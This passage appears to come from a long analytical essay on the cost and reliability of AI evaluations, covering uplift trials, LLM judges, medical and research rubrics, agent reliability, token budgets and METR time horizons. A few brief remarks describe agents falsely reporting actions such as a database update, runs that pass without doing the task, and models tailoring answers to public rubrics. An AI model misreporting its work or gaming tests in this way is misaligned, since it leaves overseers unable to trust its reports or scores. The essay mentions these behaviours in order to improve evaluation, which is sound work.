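The trial was also too small for the low success rates it found. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If the expert study in the two-stage example were this weak, the two stages together would find only 29% (0.8 × 0.36) of the models that double a beginner's odds. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

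A developer should therefore look at the upper end of the range as well as whether the result was significant. A range that ends at 2.62 is reassuring if the developer's policy is to act when a model triples a beginner's chance of success on a typical task, but the trial doesn't settle the question if the policy is to act when the chance doubles. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes only that there was probably no large effect.

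Participants worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which may have made the work easier than it would be in reality. But a determined person might spend months learning to use a model well, and other companies might build tools on top of it. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and newer models may help more. Even so, the trial measured what real beginners did, which no set of questions had done, and showed how often they succeed without a model. METR says experts had disagreed widely about that rate.

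The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and four people worked on it for over a year. Building a benchmark can cost as much. METR estimates that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million and that the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the comparison with experts, cost about $0.4 million. Benchmarks are much cheaper to repeat, but METR points out that models surpass most of them within months. METR also considers most of a trial's costs fixed, so letting the same participants use one more model adds little. It thinks finding people who can run a trial is harder than finding the money. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers 33 guidelines that may help new teams, drawn from established methods in fields such as medicine and economics.

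### Release schedules

Expert studies often take longer than companies are willing to wait. According to METR, companies usually plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session. The Center for Global Development, a research institute that works on trials in poorer countries, says a trial can take two years or more from planning to results. By then the model may no longer be available.

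Outside reviews can also arrive late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, after it had published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

While researchers study an ability, it becomes affordable to more people. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that the price of using a model with a given ability falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The biology trial took nearly eight months from start to publication. Even at the slowest estimated rate, model use that cost $100 when the trial began would have cost about $23 by the time it was published.

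A company under pressure to release a model may shorten the expert stage or leave it out. The two-stage design then loses its main protection, though the automatic tests still produce a full set of scores.

METR proposes scheduling the studies independently of model releases. Evaluators would run trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and use the results to check the automatic tests that companies would still run for every release. If a trial found that a released model was more dangerous than its scores had indicated, the company would tighten its safeguards. METR also advises companies to develop those safeguards in advance, since they can take months to build.

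Under this plan, if a model is released just after a trial begins, the next trial might not start for almost six months, and its result would take at least eight more weeks. METR considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still change the model's safeguards. A company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so an expert study has to come before the release.

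## Whether grading is easier than doing the task

Evaluators would need fewer expert studies if a cheap model could reliably grade a better one. Supporters of machine grading think this is often possible because recognising good work takes less skill than producing it. Critics reply that a grader who couldn't have written a legal argument is unlikely to spot subtle mistakes in it. If the critics are right, the supply of expert grades will still limit evaluation. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge that is right no more often than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert grades needed.

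Grading can be easier than doing the task because it takes less time or less ability. In GDPval, experts graded a task in much less time than it took to do. But they had the same occupations as the people who wrote the tasks, so this doesn't show that someone less skilled could have graded the work. A weak judge can grade a strong model only if grading also takes less ability.

### A puzzle, a memo and a research plan

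Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes 24 divisions if you try each prime number in turn. Anyone who can multiply can check the answer, 89 and 97, in one step, without knowing how the solver found it. Formal proofs have the same advantage on a much larger scale.

Some errors in a long legal memo are easier to check for than others. An assistant can confirm in minutes that a cited case exists and that the memo quotes it correctly. Deciding whether the case supports the argument takes legal training. Finding out whether the memo missed a more important case can take as long as the original research, because the memo gives no sign of what it left out.

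A research plan can be harder to grade than to write. A reviewer can check that the budget adds up and the sample is large enough, but the plan's value depends on results that don't exist yet. The surest way to grade it is to carry it out. A reviewer who only reads it has to predict what would happen, and may reject a good idea from a model that predicts better than the reviewer does.

Some evidence suggests that models check better than they solve. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a model that marked every step correct without reading it would have matched the share it wrote correctly. Exceeding that share shows some ability to check, but not how many mistakes the model caught.

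In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly. They had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then grade one another's answers without seeing the answer key. Judges caught far fewer of the mistakes that stronger models made. A better judge helped on problems of medium difficulty. But when the solver was strong, or the problem was very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All these models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

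If the pattern still holds, judges become less useful as models improve. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the judge in the earlier example, which catches 70% of the mistakes, makes an estimate from 200 expert grades as precise as one from 264 without the judge. If the mistakes are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them, the estimate is only as precise as one from 215.

### HealthBench

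Experts can make grading easier by writing down in advance what a good answer contains. The judge then needs less medical knowledge to grade medical advice, because it only has to check whether the answer includes, for example, the fact that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. The experts write these criteria only once, so grading each new model costs little.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large example. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and 262 physicians took part. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11.45 criteria per conversation in a test on 500 of the conversations, which suggests about 57,000 criteria across all 5,000.

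Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. Suppose a rubric awards 7 points for one piece of advice and 5 for another, and subtracts 8 for a dangerous recommendation. An answer with both pieces of advice gets 12 out of 12. If it also makes the dangerous recommendation, it gets 4 out of 12, or 33%.

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for guessing. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the judge scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 random examples and found scores of 0.707 for the judge with physicians and 0.681 for physicians with one another.

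The judge agreed with physicians at least as well as another physician would, but physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to who was grading, so differences in how strict the physicians were were not the main cause. Disagreement was more likely when a conversation left out information the physicians needed, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain.

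The physicians' grades also covered only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, so the comparison is weaker evidence about those.

Newer judges have done well on specific criteria too. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations, with 1,022 criteria, to Japanese healthcare. It compared nine judge setups with grades that physicians had agreed on after resolving their disagreements. The judges' F1 against those grades ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, while the F1 between two physicians grading separately was 0.756. Part of the judges' lead comes from being compared with agreed grades, which contain less noise than one physician's.

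The best judge in that study was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It did as well as Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-6.1-Sol came last of the nine judges.

A model that agrees well with physicians when grading one medical task may agree poorly with them on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 82% of the time on one set of cases, where physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, its agreement with them was about 30%. None of the eight model judges matched the physicians on all five tasks.

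Models may also be able to write the rubrics. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of ten outputs per case, made using rubrics written by clinicians and by models. The typical correlation (Kendall's τ) between a clinician's ranking and a model's was 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians. If this holds elsewhere, using models to write rubrics would cut the fixed cost as well, although correlations this low leave much room for disagreement about what a good answer is.

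### PaperBench

Rubrics can also make long pieces of work gradable. *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), uses them to grade agents' attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to divide the job into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, about 416 per paper, and each rubric took several weeks to finish.

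The judge grades one criterion at a time. It reads the paper, the rubric and the ten files in the agent's work that it rates most relevant, then gives a pass or a fail. A program combines the verdicts using weights that the rubric's writers chose. Starace and colleagues tested several judges on hand-graded attempts at five papers.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
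| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The o1 judge cost more than twelve times as much as o3-mini but was hardly more accurate. Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. At 20 hours per attempt, they would have needed 7,200 hours to grade the 360 attempts in the main experiment, while o3-mini could grade them all for about $24,000.

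A judge with an F1 of 0.83 can still produce heavily biased scores. Suppose it is right about 83% of the criteria that an attempt meets and 83% of those it doesn't, and all criteria have equal weight. An attempt that truly meets 21% of the criteria would then score 31%. The real judge's error rate must vary with the attempt, because a judge with these fixed error rates would give an empty attempt 17%, and several agents scored below 5%. This is one more reason to have experts grade some of each new agent's work.

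These models are all obsolete, both as judges and as agents. (The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.) But Hisada and colleagues also found, in November 2026, that a small judge with a detailed rubric can do about as well as a much more expensive one.

### Why splitting a rubric may not help

PaperBench's use of hundreds of criteria seems to conflict with the RAND study, in which splitting a rubric into smaller criteria didn't make GPT-4.1 more accurate. The difference is probably that in RAND's test a model split an existing rubric, which added no new knowledge, whereas PaperBench's rubrics contain details from the papers' own authors.

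Farrow and colleagues' results support this. They had models grade 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, with one correct answer and one containing a false claim in each pair. The results depended heavily on which model was the judge when the rubric was general, but less so when the rubrics stated the relevant facts. Removing the criteria that checked facts made hard cases much more difficult to tell apart, and the share of tied pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

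Splitting a criterion can also change what a score means. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one gets all 6 points. If an evaluator splits the criterion into three, one for each sign and worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. If the original criterion requires all three signs, an answer that mentions two gets nothing before the split and 4 points after it.

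*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) made changes like these to HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' real chats. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations. Splitting every combined criterion did not change the ranking of the six models. Whether the new scores are more accurate depends on what the physicians meant, since a good answer may need to mention only one warning sign.

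### What rubrics miss

A rubric can only penalise mistakes its authors foresaw. To see how much this matters, Farrow and colleagues took answers written by o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

On HealthBench, the original and altered versions most often got the same score. Counting a tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers strongly agreed that they could affect treatment. A physician writing a rubric can require the right drug but can't list every wrong dose a model might give.

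Other faults come from the people who wrote the rubric. While adapting HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found a criterion that deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions, and a rubric that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for the same advice to stop a medicine. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to look for faults in HealthBench Professional. For 89.1% of conversations, a majority of the models judged that the rubric lacked a criterion the question called for. That figure is weak evidence, because the models often disagreed about which rubrics were faulty.

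Critics also worry that models will learn to tailor their answers to the rubric. About 70% of the HealthBench criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used award points for including something, so a long answer that covers every likely point can score well and loses points only for mistakes the physicians listed. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training a model on rubric scores made its answers more complete but less factual. PaperBench hides the rubric from the agent so that it can't tailor its work to the criteria during the test, but HealthBench's rubrics are public.

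*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) describes a similar weakness in reports that models wrote about city data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% on a rubric for university students, above the 80% needed for an A-minus. But the researchers found that the models' reports used the "right words" without showing much expertise. Models did best on items such as titles and worse on abstracts and on explaining how the data measured the real world.

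Rubrics also go out of date. Medical guidelines change, and a criterion based on the old ones penalises correct advice. As models improve, more answers meet nearly every criterion, and the rubric stops separating good answers from excellent ones. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, scores moved towards the maximum as the outputs got better. Experts can add harder criteria, but this incurs part of the fixed cost again.

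A rubric written for one country can be wrong in another. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues translated it into Japanese without changing that requirement, all 54 answers from 18 models failed it. After physicians replaced the numbers with Japan's, 48 of the 54 passed.

### Judges that look for evidence

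Even with a good rubric, a judge may not have the evidence it needs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two common gaps. An agent may report that it updated a database when it didn't, and a judge that reads only the report can't tell. A medical answer may give a dose that the judge can't confirm from memory. A judge with tools can check the database, rerun the code or search for current prescribing advice.

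Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much it matters whether a judge sees the evidence behind a reply. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't include the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

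On a larger set of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items that a judge flags and the share of good ones it passes, so 0.5 is chance. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but giving the cheapest judge the source raised balanced accuracy much more than switching to the most expensive judge did.

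In another experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. Extra material can even make grading worse. When judges of news summaries saw a correct summary beside the original article, more of their complaints were unjustified, perhaps because they marked down good summaries that differed from the example. Even with the right source, the judges got about a fifth of the claims wrong.

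Searching for evidence also flags many answers that have no inserted error. Farrow and colleagues had a judge break answers into separate claims and look each one up. They used 380 pairs, each an original answer and a version with an inserted error, that the rubric had scored equally, and left out errors of omission. The search caught about 78% of the inserted errors but flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked how many of those flags were justified. If experts had to review every flagged answer at $100 each, the review would cost about $55,300 for 1,000 ordinary answers, more than half the price of having experts grade them all.

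The searches also cost money. Farrow et al. rejected a more thorough system that checks claims against medical literature because it was too expensive to run. You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence or check their work in stages, and found uneven gains. Their three benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, so they may understate the benefit on tasks where a judge has to inspect files or rerun code.

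### When the model is better than the experts

All these methods depend on experts being right, whether they write the rubric or check the judge. On some biology benchmarks, models already outperform experts. If an evaluator uses the experts' answers as the key, such a model loses marks wherever it is right and the experts are wrong, just as good models do when the key comes from a weak judge.

A rubric has the same problem. A better treatment would lose marks if the rubric's writers didn't know about it, just as answers with the correct Japanese number lost marks under the Brazilian rubric. A judge that searches the literature can't confirm an unpublished discovery.

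People don't need to be better than the model to grade its work when they can observe the result. A proof checker can confirm an argument that no mathematician would have found, and a laboratory can test whether a proposed drug works. But the result may take years, and one success doesn't show that the plan was good, since it may have been luck.

Experts can also check parts of work they couldn't have produced as a whole. PaperBench does this with its 15-minute criteria, but the papers' authors already knew what a successful replication looked like. For new research, nobody can be sure the list of parts is complete.

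Weaker graders may at least be able to rank work they could not produce themselves. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own even when they cannot match it. Such rankings would help an evaluator choose between two models, but not decide whether the better one is safe to rely on.

Evaluators can test expert graders by inserting known errors into a strong model's work, as Farrow and colleagues did. If the graders miss most of those errors, their approval of the original work means little. Catching most of them is weaker evidence that the graders are reliable, because a strong model's own mistakes may be subtler than the inserted ones.

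A better test would use real mistakes in work where the correct answer is known but hidden from the graders. For legal memos, evaluators could use questions that a court has decided since the models' training ended. For research plans, they could use experiments that scientists have finished but not yet published. Graders of different ability, both people and models, would mark the work with and without rubrics and tools.

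Evaluators need to know what share of mistakes each grader catches, and whether that share falls as the evaluated models improve. If a fixed judge keeps catching about 70% of the mistakes in each new generation of models, grading is enough easier than the task that evaluators can keep using the same judge. If the share drops, as Zhou and colleagues found with older models, evaluators will need better graders for each generation, and eventually graders better than any human expert.

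An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% requires about 350 mistakes from each generation of models. If a model gets one answer in ten wrong, collecting 350 mistakes takes about 3,500 answers that are known to be right or wrong.

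## Whether the savings hold for agents that work for hours

Cheaper grading does little to cut the cost of testing an agent, because most of that cost comes from running it. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 for every million tokens that GPT-5 wrote. At that price, an answer of 500 tokens costs half a cent, and a judge that grades it for 10 cents accounts for 95% of the bill. Now suppose an agent gets through 30 million tokens on one task, at an average of $2 per million. The run costs $60, and replacing the 10-cent judge with a free program saves less than 0.2%. (PaperBench, where a judge checks hundreds of criteria per paper, is an exception.)

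The number of runs therefore matters more than the price of grading each one. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty reduces the number of runs, but by much less than similar methods shorten tests made up of short questions.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

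Testing one agent on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while testing one on the 300 browsing tasks of Online Mind2Web cost over $450. The researchers estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the project, and left that run out.

Higher spending often bought almost no extra accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while one built on GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the cheaper agent may not be better, but the extra $1,406 bought no visible gain. According to Hugging Face, the most expensive run on GAIA cost $2,829 and scored 28.5%, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. The most expensive model gave the best score for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks.

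The scaffold accounts for part of the difference in cost. The two agents on Online Mind2Web used different scaffolds as well as different models. Claude models did better with one scaffold, and OpenAI models did better with the other. An evaluator who tries only one scaffold may therefore underrate a model, but must pay to run the whole test again for each extra scaffold.

### What repeated runs buy

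Most of these scores come from one run per task. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs per task would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Let B be the between-task variance, which measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to another. Let W be the within-task variance, which measures how much its results on the same task vary from run to run. With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

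(B + W/k)/n.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the variance between tasks (B) is 0.17 and the average variance between runs of the same task (W) is 0.08.

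The table uses similar values, B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, for a benchmark of 50 tasks.

| What the score is about | Standard error, one run per task | Standard error, eight runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| A wider class of tasks like these 50 | 7.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Only these 50 tasks | 4.5 points | 1.6 points |

Suppose a company wants to automate 50 jobs that it does every week. It doesn't need to generalise to other tasks, so B drops out of the formula, and running each job eight times cuts the error by almost two thirds. But if the 50 tasks are meant to represent software engineering in general, running each one eight times removes only a fifth of the error. Running 400 different tasks once each would cost the same in model use and reduce the error to 2.5 points.

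Somebody has to write those 350 extra tasks, though. If a task costs c to write and a run costs r, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each task about

√(Wc/(Br))

times. With c = $2,000 and r = $20, that is eight runs. If a run costs $500, it is one or two. A benchmark that 50 models will take also needs fewer repeats, because the evaluator pays for each run 50 times but writes the task only once. At $20 a run, the best number is then about one.

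Repeats help more when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because tasks that are hard for one are mostly hard for the other. If the difference between the agents' chances of success has a between-task variance of only 0.05, going from one run per task to eight reduces the standard error of the gap from 7.1 points to 3.9.

An evaluator can also save runs by stopping early on tasks whose results are already clear. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that repeats each task until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Stopping too soon can overstate an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing its first three runs, and an evaluator who stopped there would think it never fails.

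### Agents that succeed every time

So far, reliability has meant how repeatable a score is. That differs from the reliability of the agent itself, since a test can measure very precisely how often an unreliable agent succeeds. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Enough runs will show that both score 50%. But a company could safely give the second agent the tasks it always succeeds at, while the company would have to check everything the first agent did.

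To tell the two apart, evaluators count a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all k runs. Over eight runs, the first agent scores 0.4% and the second scores 50%. Counting a task as passed if any run succeeds would instead raise the first agent's score. Evaluators can use the same eight runs to estimate the score for smaller values of k. If an agent passes six of the eight, 15 of the 28 pairs of runs consist of two successes, so its estimated chance of succeeding twice is 54%.

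The best-known example is τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customers' requests and look up or change records in a database. Hugging Face reports that an agent passed 60% of tasks on a single run but only 25% on all eight runs. If it had a 60% chance of passing each task, it would have passed only 1.7% of them eight times in a row. The reported figures would fit an agent that always passes a quarter of the tasks and has a 47% chance of passing each of the others.

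Consistent success is weak evidence of ability on its own. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks, presumably because the right response there was to leave the records alone. It would have passed the same 38% on all eight runs, so an evaluator needs to check what an agent did to pass the tasks it passes consistently.

Results from 2026 differ on how much the reliability of agents has improved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues quoted by Hugging Face, used twelve measures and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. By April, the leaderboard had stopped testing new models so that its team could work on reliability. But the UK's AI Security Institute, in work described below, found that newer models succeed more consistently on hard tasks, although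 they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. The findings may differ partly because the two groups measured different things. A new model can succeed more often on any given task and still fail unpredictably on the harder tasks that people now give it.

High reliability is especially expensive to confirm. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds on a task at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure. At $60 a run, that costs $18,000 for one task. METR does not report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks and the results would be very sensitive to broken ones.

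### Token budgets

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a run that hasn't succeeded. Most set a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may read and write on a task. A low budget saves money but can make the agent look less capable than it is.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested frontier models with token budgets from low to very high. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. In the institute's own collection of short hacking challenges, about 8% of tasks were never solved with fewer than 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. In a longer exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

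The token budget has a large effect on estimates of how long a task a model can handle. UK AISI estimated the length, in human working time, of hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. UK AISI says the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The size of the increase is therefore much less certain than its direction.

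Low token budgets can also hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Evaluators who keep the budget fixed to make their comparisons fair may therefore underestimate how far ahead the newest model is.

When an agent is given a higher token limit, most of the extra money goes to runs that still fail. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It solves 30, using 1.5 million tokens on each, and reaches the limit on the other 20. At $2 per million tokens, the test costs $190. With a limit of 50 million, the agent solves ten more tasks, using 20 million tokens on each, and reaches the limit on the last ten. The score rises from 60% to 80%, and the cost rises to $1,490, about two thirds of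 which is spent on the ten failures.

One set of long runs can show how an agent's success rate changes with its token budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to pay for a separate test at each budget. If an agent solves a task after 8 million tokens, the same run counts as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. This assumes the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller limit.

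In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, more reasoning left the score the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. This seems to conflict with the results above, but Kapoor and colleagues changed how much a model could reason, and for Anthropic's models the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens. AISI gave agents millions of tokens for the entire task, enough to run their code, find a mistake and try again. Chance also affects the leaderboard's comparisons more. On a 50-task benchmark with W = 0.10, the difference between two one-run scores has a standard error of about 6 points even when both runs use the same tasks, so a modest improvement could easily appear as a lower score.

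Extra tokens do not help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because a model can't learn from a conversation about health whether its answer is right. A cheap test is good enough for work like that. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores can also level off because of how the test is designed. For example, if the scaffold doesn't let an agent retry a failed step, the agent would have little use for a larger budget. The paper recommends reporting the whole curve of scores against token budget, along with the rules of the test.

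Even a high token budget needs a limit. In earlier tests of hacking ability, UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points, a rise of 20 points takes 16 times as many tokens. An evaluator who stops while the score is still rising has found only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks.

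### How METR measures longer tasks

METR uses human working time as a common scale for tasks of very different kinds. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. It then runs an agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

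1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it has an even chance. With H = 4 and β = 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The thousand runs should take only about a day, but METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need repair, and several reviewers have to check runs in which the agent may have passed without doing the task.

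The human times also contain errors. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. But METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, which can make the times too short. If two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. A third person who gives up after 12 hours isn't counted, although their failure suggests that the task usually takes longer than 6 hours.

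*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to see how much this matters. Taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The re-analysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling rate could be wrong as well.

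Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a straight line on METR's chart may not show that models improved at a steady rate.

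The estimates became much less precise as models approached the longest tasks. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark had few very long tasks, that METR had often guessed how long they take humans instead of measuring it, and that the model was close to solving every task. By May 2026, METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

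These ranges apply to the broader of the two questions in the table above, because they allow for METR having chosen entirely different tasks. When METR changed some of its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026), which more runs on the old tasks would not have revealed.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published new estimates on 20 November and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and others that are more open-ended.

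*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tests and said these failures did not surprise him.

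Grading is expensive again for the open-ended tasks, because no program can decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful. METR's researchers had to read the designs themselves.

Timing people on the tasks is another growing expense. Suppose METR wants three successful attempts at a 40-hour task and pays $100 an hour. Timing one task costs $12,000, or $24,000 if half the attempts fail, so timing 50 such tasks costs between $600,000 and $1.2 million. Each attempt also takes a person a week or more. An evaluator can ask experts to guess the times instead, but then the horizon of a very capable model depends mainly on guesses.

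*tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the time a task takes a person is probably not enough to explain how hard it is for AI, and is getting hard to measure. It proposes recording several features of each task, including the combined cost of the people and AI that complete it. An evaluator could calculate this cost from timesheets and model bills for ordinary projects where people already work with AI. But the cost falls as AI improves, so an evaluator using it to measure difficulty would have to record which models people had at the time.

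### Who can afford a credible test

Hugging Face argues that high costs are concentrating evaluation in the companies that build the models. Testing six models on PaperBench, with three runs of each, costs over $150,000, which few university groups can pay. METR can't cover every model either, and those it listed without a time horizon in May included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

The risk is that developers then choose which tests to run and which results to publish. But foundations and governments can afford to run many of these tests too. Eight runs of everything on the leaderboard would cost $320,000, a sixth of what the biology trial with 153 beginners cost. Tests of week-long tasks would be harder to afford. If one run takes a billion tokens at $2 per million, eight runs of each of 50 tasks would cost $800,000 per model.

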